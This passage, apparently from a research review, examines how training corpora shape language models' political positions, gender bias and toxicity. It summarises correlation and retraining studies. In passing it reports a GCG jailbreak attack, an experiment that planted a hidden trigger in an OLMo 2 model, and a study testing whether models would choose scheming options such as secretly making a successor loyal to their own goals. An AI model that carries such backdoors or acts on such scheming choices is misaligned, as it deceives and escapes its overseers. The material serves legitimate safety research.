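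They excluded the parts devoted to code and mathematics, sampled 500,000 documents from Dolma 3 Mix and 200,000 from most of the other sets, then removed text that wasn't in English. They used reservoir sampling, which gives every document the same chance of selection in a single pass. It keeps the first $N$ documents, then lets each later document, the $k$-th, replace a random one in the sample with probability $N/k$.

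Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one model labelled a document as political, that model's label was used. If one labelled it left-leaning and the other right-leaning, Gemma's label was used.

| Training text | Documents labelled | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 Mix (Olmo 3 pretraining) | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
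| Dolmino Mix (Olmo 3 mid-training) | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon2) | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT (Olmo 3) | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci DPO (Olmo 3) | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every set, most of all in the SFT data, though more than 93% of each set is neutral. The exact ratios are uncertain. On 2,923 news articles that people had labelled, the pair of models correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true left-to-right ratios could be higher. The models also classified 14% of the neutral articles as political, more than twice the share they classified as political in Dolma 3. As with GPT-4o's toxicity labels, the test doesn't show how common such mistakes are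 on ordinary web pages, or whether they skew left or right.

As a second check, Ceron and colleagues looked at which news outlets the political documents came from. In Dolma 3, about 85% of the documents that matched an outlet on their list came from a left-leaning one. But 74 of the 94 outlets on the list counted as left-leaning, so even a corpus with the same number of articles from each outlet would have had 79% from left-leaning ones.

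### From leanings to policy positions

A single ratio per corpus is too little to correlate with anything, so the team also scored eight policy issues. GPT-5.4 mini labelled documents as supporting, opposing or neutral on each issue. If $S$ documents support a policy and $O$ oppose it, the corpus's score is

$$\frac{S - O}{S + O}.$$

In the Pile, 1,061 sampled documents supported more environmental protection and 313 opposed it, which gives a score of 0.54.

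To score the models, the team used 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries. One statement was that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. Language models often change their answer when the wording changes, so the team used six versions of each statement, including a negated one, with 12 different instructions. They sampled 30 answers to each combination, or 2,160 per statement. They then averaged the answers on each issue to get a score from −1 (consistent opposition) to 1 (consistent support).

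Most of the models supported social welfare, environmental protection, international cooperation and minority rights, and opposed free-market policies, budget cuts and limits on immigration. Pythia was the main exception and slightly favored limits on immigration. The models had only weak positions on law and order, as did most of the corpora.

| Model | Compared with | $r$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
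| Olmo 3 base | Dolma 3 Mix | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 base | Dolmino Mix | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3 after SFT | Dolci SFT | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 after DPO | Dolci DPO | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct (final) | Dolci DPO | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The study's headline correlation of 0.88 is the average of these seven, five of which come from versions of Olmo 3. Pythia's correlation isn't statistically significant, which the team attributes to the model's many invalid answers.

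The correlation was already above 0.9 for the Olmo 3 base model and rose only slightly after SFT. Ceron and colleagues take this to mean that pretraining had largely determined the model's positions. But the SFT data leans the same way as the pretraining data on all eight issues, so a model that learned its positions from either would end up with much the same positions.

### What eight policy issues can establish

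Each correlation rests on eight points, one per issue. The usual 95% interval for a correlation over $n$ points is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh} r \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right).$$

For $r = 0.88$ and $n = 8$, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98, so the true correlation could be anywhere from moderate to almost perfect. Averaging the seven correlations doesn't narrow this interval as much as averaging results from seven independent studies would, because all seven correlations use the same eight issues.

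The team's definitions of the issues also make a high correlation easy to get. Supporting the policy is the left-leaning position on four issues, such as "expanded social welfare", and the right-leaning position on the other four, such as "restrictive migration policy". Any corpus or model that generally leans left will therefore tend to score above zero on the first four and below zero on the others. A model that leaned left by exactly the same amount on every issue would have a correlation of 0.90 with the Pile, based on the published counts, even though it had learned nothing about how the strength of the Pile's positions varies from issue to issue.

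The high correlations are therefore good evidence that the corpora and the models lean the same way overall, but they only weakly support the claim that a model learned its position on a particular issue, such as immigration, from its corpus's text on that issue. A stricter test would score every issue so that a positive number always meant left-leaning, then check whether the model leans furthest on the same issues as the corpus.

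Comparing different model families could help if their corpora disagreed, but the scores of the pretraining corpora correlate with each other at 0.96 on average. For RefinedWeb and the Pile, the figure is 0.997. If Falcon2 correlates with RefinedWeb at $a = 0.88$ and RefinedWeb correlates with the Pile at $b = 0.997$, then Falcon2's correlation with the Pile has to lie within

$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)},$$

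which is between 0.84 and 0.91. Falcon2 didn't train on the Pile, yet it must match the Pile about as well as it matches its own corpus. It also matches the Pile better than Pythia does, though Pythia's score is unreliable.

The corpora probably agree because they all contain a lot of text from the public web. Two corpora with no named dataset in common can still contain the same web page, or pages by people with similar views. The models' opinions could then come from one kind of text that every corpus includes, such as news or academic writing, while the rest of the corpus happens to lean the same way. In that case the correlation would be just as high, but changing the rest of the corpus would have little effect on the model.

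Random errors in the scores usually lower the correlation, and Pythia's invalid answers may have done so. Errors that affect both sets of scores can raise it. The labels for the corpora came from language models, which may have political leanings. If GPT-5.4 mini tends to read an ambiguous page as supporting climate action, the views in the corpus will seem closer to a language model's than they are.

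The team checked GPT-5.4 mini's labels against those of two people on 200 Dolma documents. It found 84% of the positions on average, and 78% of the positions it reported were correct. This is fairly good, but on some issues fewer than 30 of the documents took a side, too few to rule out a modest bias in the labels. Ceron and colleagues say their correlations don't show that changing the data would change the model. To test that, someone would have to retrain the model on altered data.

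### Supreme Court cases

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with more data points, used 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, gun control and voting rights. Political scientists had already asked between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans about each case, so the researchers could compare a model with the public as well as with its corpus.

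They asked eight models for their view of each ruling 30 times, using six versions of the question. They then searched the training data for keywords such as "lethal injection" and the names of the parties, and had Llama 3 70B rate from 1 to 5 how strongly each document supported the ruling. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with those of a human annotator.

Two post-trained versions of the first OLMo correlated with Dolma at 0.57 and 0.63. With 32 cases, the confidence interval for the higher figure runs from about 0.36 to 0.80. Neither version correlated significantly with the survey respondents, either as a whole or split by party. The researchers also compared the correlations directly, using a test for correlations that share the same cases, and found that both versions correlated significantly more strongly with Dolma than with the human groups.

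This partly addresses the concern that such correlations reflect only a general left-wing lean. If OLMo had taken the left-leaning side in each case, it should have matched the Democratic respondents quite well. Some of the corpus scores are also far from public opinion. In *Jones v. Mississippi*, a case about life sentences for juveniles, the ruling's average score across documents in Dolma was 4.01 out of 5, while only 29% of respondents agreed with it.

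But OLMo's match with its own corpus was not unusual. Six of the eight models correlated significantly with each of Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR, whichever text they had trained on, including GPT-4o, whose training data is secret. The other two, BLOOMZ and T0, did not correlate significantly with the public corpora closest to their own training data. As with Falcon2 and the Pile, a model's agreement with a corpus doesn't show that it trained on that corpus. The labelling has a similar weakness, because Llama 3 70B rated the documents and was also one of the eight models.

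Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between OLMo's answers and its post-training data, which seems to conflict with the 0.96 for Olmo 3's SFT data. But only 15 of the 32 cases had any relevant documents in the SFT data, and only 10 had any in the preference data used for DPO. With 10 cases, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant, so even a link as strong as the one with Dolma would probably have gone undetected. The study therefore provides very little evidence on whether post-training data affects a model's opinions.

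### Gender and occupations

Gender stereotypes are easier to count than political positions because a program can look for words like "she" and "he". *The Pile* (2021), which introduced the corpus of the same name, reports that "military" and "criminal" occurred disproportionately in sentences with "he", and "married" and "happy" in sentences with "she". It also reports similar tests for religion and race but doesn't compare any of the counts with a model.

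Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, compared the make-up of the Dolma corpus with the biases of the first OLMo 7B. They sampled up to 100,000 Dolma documents for each of 220 occupations and counted male and female words in the sentences that mentioned that occupation. Only 28 occupations occurred more often with female words than with male words. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at about 85%.

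They then collected more than three million responses to prompts such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]…", and kept those with words of only one gender. The base model's responses followed the counts closely but exaggerated the imbalances. The table shows how far the average occupation was from an even split between men and women. A value of 0.25 would mean a 75% to 25% split.

| Text | Average distance from an even split |
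|---|---|
| Dolma sample | 0.25 |
| OLMo 7B base | 0.35 |
| OLMo 7B after SFT | 0.21 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct (SFT and DPO) | 0.25 |

By these figures, the Instruct model is exactly as biased as the corpus but in the opposite direction, over-representing women in most occupations. Its correlation with the corpus was also much weaker than the base model's. Part of the change could come from the prompts, since the base model continued unfinished sentences while the other two models answered questions.

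The SFT data doesn't obviously explain the shift towards women, since 61% of its gendered words near occupations were male, though this is more balanced than in Dolma. The DPO data is a more likely explanation. Its preferred answers leaned male by 12.8% on average, and its rejected answers by 20.4%. DPO makes the rejected answers less likely, so it could push a model towards writing about women even though both sets of answers lean male. Someone who counted over the whole dataset would find more men and expect the opposite effect.

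The mismatch is larger in Olmo 3. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked the 7-billion-parameter model for short life stories about workers in 15 occupations without specifying their gender. The odds that a story was about a woman were 2.31 times as high after SFT as in the base model, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. For an occupation where half of the base model's stories were about women, the share would rise to 70%, 73% and 76% after the respective stages.

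In the SFT data, most mentions of these occupations referred to men. Female words such as "she" and "mother" were 7.7% more common than male ones across the whole dataset, but Gadhia and colleagues consider this difference too small to explain the change.

However, they may have counted the wrong half of the data. Their classifier labelled occupations using only the user's side of each conversation, while SFT usually trains a model to predict only the answers. If users mostly asked about male engineers and the sample answers mostly made up female ones, the count would show mostly men, but the model would still learn to write about women. Repeating the count on the answers would be an easy way to check this.

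Post-training also left the order of the occupations largely unchanged. Olmo 3 was still far more likely to write about a female secretary than a female carpenter. A correlation with the pretraining corpus could therefore stay high at every stage while the model wrote about more and more women, because $r$ does not depend on the overall share of women. Explaining such a shift requires comparing the shares themselves.

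### Bias that word counts don't predict

Some biases appear even in sentences without any strongly gendered words. Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*, used the Pile to score how strongly each word goes with "she" rather than "he":

$$\delta(w) = \log \frac{p(w, \text{she})}{p(w, \text{he})} - \log \frac{p(\text{she})}{p(\text{he})},$$

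where $p(w, \text{she})$ is the frequency with which the word $w$ occurs near "she". They used ChatGPT to write thousands of sentences from words with scores near zero, in pairs such as "We appreciate that he's here" and "We appreciate that she's here". They counted a model as neutral on a pair if it made neither version more than 1.65 times as likely as the other. Across their tests, the 28 models were neutral on only 9% to 41% of the pairs.

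Belem and colleagues argue that a model that had learned its corpus's statistics should prefer neither pronoun in these sentences. But the second term of the formula removes the effect of how common each pronoun is. If "he" were twice as common as "she" in the corpus, a word with a score of zero would occur near "he" twice as often as near "she". A model that reproduced this perfectly would prefer "he" by two to one and fail the test. So the 22 of 28 models that preferred "he's here" may have been following the corpus.

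It is harder to explain why some models preferred "she". On the shortest sentences, Pythia-12B favoured "she" more often than "he", by 21 percentage points. Meta's OPT 6.7B, which trained partly on the Pile, favoured "he" by 51 points.

The Pythia models also differed among themselves. The 12-billion-parameter model was neutral on 31% of the shortest pairs and the 6.9-billion-parameter model on only 12%, with no steady trend across the seven sizes tested. All seven trained on the Pile, so the word counts were the same for all of them. The differences must come from something else, such as model size or random starting parameters.

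## Training models on different data to test causes

A retraining test compares models that differ only in their training text. This isolates the effect of the text, which is hard to do by comparing two model families because they also differ in size, architecture and training recipe.

### What a comparison of released models leaves open

Suppose Pythia-12B insults people more often than the Olmo 3 7B base model does. This could be because the Pile contains more abuse than Dolma 3. But Olmo 3 also trained on about twenty times as many tokens, and its mid-training included chat-style data. Either difference could also explain the gap.

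Let $Y(D, R)$ be the rate of insults from a model with training corpus $D$ and recipe $R$, where the recipe covers everything except the text. The gap between two released models is then a sum of two parts:

$$Y(D_1,R_1) - Y(D_2,R_2) = \big[Y(D_1,R_1) - Y(D_2,R_1)\big] + \big[Y(D_2,R_1) - Y(D_2,R_2)\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of the text, and the second is the effect of the recipe. Measuring the released models gives only the total of the two, because nobody has trained the intermediate model, a Pythia trained on Dolma 3. A retraining test keeps the recipe fixed, so it measures the effect of the text directly.

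Open-data models make such tests practical. A researcher can take OLMo's published training data, change the part suspected of causing the harmful output, and train a new model on the altered data with the published code. If only a model's weights were public, the researcher would have to guess both the training data and the training procedure.

If a researcher deletes every forum thread from a corpus, the new model has to train on fewer tokens, repeat some of the remaining text or use replacement text. Each option makes a slightly different experiment, so even a single change to the data needs some care.

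Chance also affects the result. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, retrained OLMo 2 models several times from the same checkpoint, on the same text in the same order, and still got different results. They put this down to noise from splitting the work across GPUs. If a measurement varies between runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between two averages of $n$ runs each has a standard error of

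$$\sigma\sqrt{2/n}.$$

If results from training runs on the same corpus have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the difference between two corpora with one run each has a standard error of 4.2 points, so a difference of 5 points could easily be due to chance. Many studies have only one run per corpus because large models are so expensive to train.

### Adding 4chan to the training data

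Developers usually filter toxic text out of training data because they expect a model to imitate it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether this filtering is wise when the model will be modified further before anyone uses it.

Li and colleagues trained models with the 1-billion-parameter OLMo architecture on mixtures of clean and toxic text. The clean text came from C4, a filtered web corpus, and the toxic text came from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a great deal of abuse. The amount of C4 was the same for every model, while the proportion of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each of the six mixtures, with different random seeds.

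All the models trained on the same amount of clean text, so none lost useful text to make room for 4chan, but the models with more 4chan text also trained for longer. The team therefore compared the models again after equal numbers of training tokens. Accuracy on MMLU was 31.2% with no 4chan text, 32.1% at 10%, 32.8% at 20% and 31.4% at 25%. Guessing would score 25%, so all the models did poorly, but the 4chan text hadn't visibly harmed them. Their average on eight other benchmarks stayed at 51% or 52%.

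To measure toxicity, the team took 3,000 prompts from each of two datasets, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. ToxiGen contains harmless statements and toxic ones aimed at 13 demographic groups. RealToxicityPrompts contains unfinished texts that models tend to complete with toxic language. The team then used Perspective API to score the models' outputs on a scale from 0 to 100.

The team tried several ways to make the models less toxic but concentrated on steering, which changes a model's internal state as it generates text. The 1-billion-parameter model has 384 attention heads, components that pass information between tokens. For each head, a simple classifier called a probe learns to distinguish toxic text from harmless text using only that head's output. Steering then shifts the outputs of the 30 heads with the best probes towards the outputs associated with harmless text.

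The table compares the clean model with the one whose training data included 10% 4chan text. Loss is measured on ordinary web text, and a higher loss means the treatment has damaged the model's general ability.

| Treatment | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: RealToxicity | Clean: loss | 4chan: ToxiGen | 4chan: RealToxicity | 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
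| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the 4chan model was more toxic, as anyone would expect. After every treatment, it was less toxic than the clean model.

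Comparing the two models at the same steering strength overstates the 4chan model's advantage, because the same setting damages it more. Strong steering raised its loss by 0.61, so the probability it gave the correct next token fell, on average, to little more than half what it had been. The clean model's loss rose by only 0.28. It is fairer to compare the 4chan model under medium steering with the clean model under strong steering, because their losses are nearly equal. The 4chan model then has a large advantage on ToxiGen (8.2 against the clean model's 19.8) but none on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

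Li and colleagues also trained probes on ToxiGen text. If the steering used those same probes, it would naturally work best on ToxiGen.

The DPO result may matter more in practice because many developers already use DPO. After DPO, the 4chan model was about half as toxic as the clean model on RealToxicityPrompts, with almost no extra loss. After SFT, the two models differed by only about two points.

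### Why toxic text might help

Li and colleagues think that a model needs to see enough toxic text to represent toxicity separately from other concepts. A model has far more concepts to represent than it has dimensions to put them in, so the directions for different concepts overlap. Let $v$ be the direction for toxicity and $u$ the direction for something harmless, such as informal speech, both of length one. Steering subtracts $\alpha v$ from the internal state, which also moves the state along $u$ by

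$$-\alpha\,(v \cdot u).$$

If the overlap $v \cdot u$ is 0.8, a push of 10 units away from toxicity also pushes the model 8 units away from informal speech. If the overlap is 0.3, the side effect is only 3 units. In a toy model with four dimensions and twelve features, the team found that a rare feature overlapped less with the others as they gave the model more examples of it.

The evidence from the language models supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Probes separated toxic from harmless text more accurately in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one, by about one percentage point on average. The 4chan model also had more heads with very accurate probes, which helps because steering uses only the heads whose probes are most accurate. Li and colleagues also found that, of the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction, about 11 were toxic words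 in the 4chan model and about 6 in the clean one.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the models kept getting better at detecting toxicity as the share of 4chan text grew, but steering worked best at 10% and became less effective beyond that.

A test of deliberate attacks was less conclusive. The team used GCG, a method that searches for a string of characters that will make a model comply with a harmful request. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 requests to the clean model and 38.5% of those to the 4chan model. With only 200 requests, this gap could easily be chance. Without steering, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time on each model.

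The experiment's data mix is also very different from a real corpus. Mendu and colleagues' audit found toxic hate and violence on about 0.3% of the pages in both C4 and FineWeb, so the "clean" text contained some toxic material, and 10% 4chan is a very large share by comparison. Li and colleagues tested nothing between 0% and 5%, the range that matters most to a developer deciding whether to filter. They call 10% a sweet spot only for models and datasets as small as theirs. Each model took at most 192 GPU-hours to train, compared with about 1.4 million for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think.

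### Experiments that favor filtering

Li and colleagues built on an earlier study that found drawbacks as well as benefits in filtering. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different versions of C4 and the Pile. For some versions, they removed documents whose Perspective API scores were above a threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.3, left only 61% of C4.

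Stricter filtering made the models less likely to write toxic text but worse at recognizing it, even after fine-tuning for that task. It also lowered their scores on general question answering, by 2.7% on average at the strictest threshold. The models that recognized toxicity best were trained on data from which the *least* toxic documents had been removed. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the question-answering scores may have fallen simply because the filtered corpora were smaller. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the amount of clean text constant.

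Longpre and colleagues also found that filtering for quality made models more likely to write toxic text. One reason may be that books scored high on quality but contained more profanity and sexual content than other sources. Ai2 filtered Dolma 3 with a trained quality classifier but lists no toxicity filter, so quality filtering could have made Olmo 3 more toxic too. But Ai2's classifier learned from different examples of good text, and nobody has published a test of its effect on toxicity.

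The best evidence for filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether removing text about hazardous biology before training would keep a model ignorant of the subject. The researchers trained several models on 550 billion tokens, using the same architecture as the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A less strict version ran some of the flagged documents through a trained classifier and restored those classified as harmless.

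The team measured hazardous knowledge with questions on related but less dangerous biology. When the models rated each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models scored no better than chance. Their general abilities showed no clear loss. They still lacked the hazardous knowledge after the team trained them on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. According to O'Brien and colleagues, other defenses usually fail within a few hundred steps.

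The filtered models could still use the information if someone put it in the prompt. Filtering kept the knowledge out of the parameters, but it didn't make the models refuse to discuss the subject.

### Experiments that favor teaching about harm

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied how training data affects a model's compliance with harmful requests. They scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of those pages. All the models then had the same safety training, after which they rarely complied with harmful requests. Differences in compliance appeared only after the team fine-tuned the models further on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training.

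After training on mathematics, a model pretrained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests. A model pretrained on only the safest pages complied slightly more often, at 43.8%. Adding unsafe pages that another model had rewritten to explain their dangers lowered the rate to 33.6%. Adding conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests lowered it to 25.1%, and adding educational texts about why the behavior is wrong lowered it to 20.0%.

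The gap between 38.8% and 43.8% is small enough that another pair of training runs might reverse it. The fall to 20.0% is much larger, but it shows the benefit of adding lessons about harm. It is weak evidence about whether developers should leave the original abuse in the corpus, because the models that did best were never trained on that abuse in its original wording.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same materials to study timing. They trained models only on safe text until they added the lessons, which they did from the start, after 20% of pretraining, after 60%, or not at all. With ordinary sampling, the base model that never got the lessons was the least safe, and those that got them after 20% or 60% were the safest. Probes could separate safe from harmful text more cleanly when the lessons started earlier,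 which fits Li and colleagues' explanation. The four main settings didn't include a model trained on unfiltered web text, so the study can't show that filtering made anything worse.

### Whether these results conflict

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the apparent conflict comes from treating two kinds of harm as one. A dangerous fact is precise and appears in relatively few documents, so a filter can remove nearly all of them. Rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime is a tendency, which a model can learn without learning any particular fact. They found support for this explanation in Maini and colleagues' models, where filtering gave no consistent protection against further fine-tuning.

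The distinction fits the evidence so far, though no study has tested both kinds of harm in the same set of models. It also explains why success in removing biology text doesn't settle whether to remove toxic text. Deleting a few thousand pages won't keep a model from learning insults, and a model that didn't recognize an insult would be of little use to a forum moderator.

The results on toxic text agree more than the papers' titles suggest. Longpre and colleagues and Li and colleagues both found that training on more toxic text makes a base model write more of it and recognize it better. The dispute is about what happens after the base model gets further treatment, and the evidence that toxic text helps at that stage comes mainly from one set of small models. Developers have good reason to filter out toxic text if they plan to release a base model without further training, but they should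 probably test training with and without it if they plan to use DPO or steering.

These results also complicate tracing. The 4chan text $S$ could make an insult more likely from the base model ($\Delta(S) > 0$) but less likely from the same model after DPO ($\Delta(S) < 0$). A researcher who calculates influence on a base model could therefore blame documents that made the final assistant more polite.

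### Text about misbehaving AI

A model might also learn how to behave from what people write about AI. Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that lie or seize power, and a model acting as an AI assistant could draw on them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with 6.9-billion-parameter models, starting from the unfiltered model that O'Brien and colleagues published.

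They compared it with three other models. For one, they removed documents that mentioned AI or hostile non-human minds, about 9% of the pretraining data, and repeated other documents to make up the difference. For the other two, they kept the original text and added synthetic documents, such as news articles and science fiction, amounting to about 1% of the tokens. In these documents, an AI faced a difficult choice, and it behaved badly in one model's set and well in the other's.

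The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. A typical question asked whether the model would secretly make its successor loyal to its own goals. Some questions were drawn from articles and others from textbooks. The synthetic documents covered only the situations in the article questions, so the textbook questions show whether what the model learned also applied to situations the documents didn't cover.

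| Pretraining text | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

The stories of good AI had by far the largest effect, which also appeared on the textbook questions. The evidence that stories of bad AI cause bad behavior is weaker. A model picking at random would make the bad choice half the time, so 45% and 51% could both come from models with hardly any preference. The increase also didn't appear on the textbook questions, and the team had the budget for only one training run per model. The fall from 45% to 31% after filtering is more convincing, though the filter removed ordinary text about AI as well as frightening text.

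Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same SFT and DPO training, based on Ai2's recipe and data for Olmo 3. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the unfiltered model still made the bad choice on 34% of the article questions, and the model trained on good stories did so on 9%. The model trained on stories of bad AI now did better than the unfiltered one. This resembles what Li and colleagues found with 4chan data, and Tice and colleagues suggest the same explanation, that early exposure makes a behavior easier to correct later.

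Adding the good stories only near the end of base-model training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. Models trained on the stories scored two to four points lower on average across seven ability benchmarks. Adding the stories throughout training lowered accuracy on one of these benchmarks, a set of easy science questions, from 85% to 74%.

The experiment measured only multiple-choice answers from fairly weak models, and none of the questions tested for toxicity or bias. But it shows that text describing how a kind of character behaves can change how the model behaves in that role. Exact-match search is unlikely to find such text.

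### Retraining from a checkpoint

Each training run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 GPU-hours, more than most university groups can devote to one question. Starting from a saved checkpoint takes less compute because the researcher repeats only part of the training.

In 2023, Pythia's developers tested whether pronouns in the training data affect a model's gender bias. According to Nadkarni and colleagues, the developers swapped masculine and feminine pronouns late in pretraining and measured the effect on the model's bias. For example, "The carpenter picked up his hammer" would become "The carpenter picked up her hammer." Because only the pronouns change, this can test whether they cause a difference in bias, which a correlation can't show.

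The design has two weaknesses for studying bias. The model has already been trained on a lot of text with the original pronouns, so a small effect late in training wouldn't show that pronouns had little influence earlier. Swapping pronouns also leaves other signs of gender unchanged, such as first names, so some of the altered text would be odd.

Nadkarni and colleagues turned the approach into a general method and tried it on factual questions. They found questions that an OLMo 2 model had just learned to answer at a given checkpoint, then searched the batch of text immediately before that checkpoint for related documents. They replaced these with unrelated documents and retrained the model from the previous checkpoint, which took only 500 steps for the 1-billion-parameter model and 150 for the 7-billion-parameter one.

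One experiment used BM25, the word-matching formula, to find the 1,000 most relevant documents for each question. Replacing these documents cut the smaller model's accuracy on newly learned science questions from 90% to 48%, and the larger model's accuracy on MMLU questions from 85% to 47%. Moving relevant documents earlier raised the larger model's accuracy from 12% to 59% on science questions it hadn't yet learned. Choosing documents by semantic search had a smaller effect in every case.

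At least for facts, these results give some support to OLMoTrace's untested assumption that shared wording is a sign of influence. But BM25 finds shared words anywhere in a document, while OLMoTrace finds long verbatim matches. The team also replaced thousands of documents at once, so the results don't show that any particular match mattered.

Accuracy can also drop by chance. The team selected only questions that the original models had answered correctly. When they retrained the models on exactly the same text, accuracy on these questions fell to between 78% and 90%. A researcher who compared the altered model with the original checkpoint, instead of with these repeat runs, would have blamed the missing documents for that drop as well.

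A separate test used simple facts, such as which country a place is in. Replacing every document that mentioned both the place and the country lowered accuracy, but left it at least 30 points above the score for always giving the most common answer. The models lost the facts completely only when the team replaced every document that mentioned either one, which made up 17% to 44% of the text. So a model can learn to connect two things from documents that never mention them together, and a count of how often "librarian" appears near "shy" could miss much of the text the model learned the stereotype from.

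The main limitation of these experiments is that they cover only a few hundred steps near the start of training, when the models were learning fast. They can't show whether the effect would last to the end of pretraining, let alone through post-training.

### Many experiments in one run

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, saved compute by running ten unrelated experiments in a single training run. They retrained the smallest OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens, changing 1.8% of the text across all ten experiments. One experiment planted a hidden trigger that made the model repeat its prompt, and another inserted facts about invented people and things. They didn't need to train a comparison model because Ai2 had already published one trained on the original text in the same order.

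Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies and gave much the same results. The changes had little other effect on the model, which scored 55.2% on 10,000 unrelated questions, against 55.5% for Ai2's version.

In one of the repeated experiments, the model completed 74.4% of the test passages word for word, although none of them had appeared verbatim in its training text. An exact-match search that finds no match therefore doesn't prove that the model invented a passage.

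Sharing a run works only if the experiments don't affect each other. To check this in advance, Bordt and Pawelczyk continued training from a checkpoint with one experiment at a time, then measured the outcomes of all the others. They found no sign of interference among the experiments they could test this way. The check can detect interference. When they trained a model on the answers to an easy science test, its score on a harder one rose by 6.2 points.

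Toxicity experiments would often fail this check. Adding 10% 4chan text could change almost anything the model writes, and Bordt and Pawelczyk warn against changing a large share of the data. They also advise caution when two experiments target similar behavior, so tests of insults and stereotypes might need separate runs. The design would suit something narrower, such as inserting a stereotype about an invented profession at several frequencies to find how many mentions it takes for the model to repeat it. Bordt and Pawelczyk have released software for such experiments from OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 checkpoints.

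### Small models on many corpora

A third way to save compute is to train many small models, each on a different corpus, and let other researchers reuse them. Ai2 built one such suite, DataDecide, to help developers predict which corpus would work best for a larger model. Researchers could also give all its models the same prompts and compare how often each one produces a stereotype, without training any new models.

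Such a comparison holds the architecture and recipe fixed, unlike one between Pythia and Olmo 3. But two corpora can differ in sources, filters and subjects all at once. If one model stereotypes librarians more than another, the researcher learns that the choice of corpus matters but not which part of the corpus is responsible.

Longpre and colleagues trained nine models on versions of the Pile that each lacked one type of text. Removing books lowered their overall measure of toxic output by 6.2%, although books made up only about 7% of the data. Removing a collection of web pages of about the same size lowered it by 5.2%, and removing Wikipedia raised it by 4.2%. These are some of the most direct measurements of where a model's toxicity comes from, but they aren't very precise. On one of the three tests behind the overall measure, the score fell from 4.6 to 4.0 without books, with a margin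 of error of 0.7 or 0.8 on each figure.

Small models may also fail to show what a large one would do. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiments, the planted trigger worked even in a model with 179 million parameters, but only models with at least 546 million could solve the inserted mathematics problems. A small model might learn crude insults as readily as a large one but be too weak to learn a stereotype that depends on understanding a story. Researchers could then conclude little about Olmo 3 from finding no bias in the small models.

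## Finding the training stage where harmful behaviour appears

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so it helps to know which part of the training data to change. Ai2 publishes checkpoints after each training stage, and comparing them can narrow the search. If a model refuses to write insults after SFT but writes them after DPO, a researcher can start with a few hundred thousand preference pairs instead of billions of web pages.

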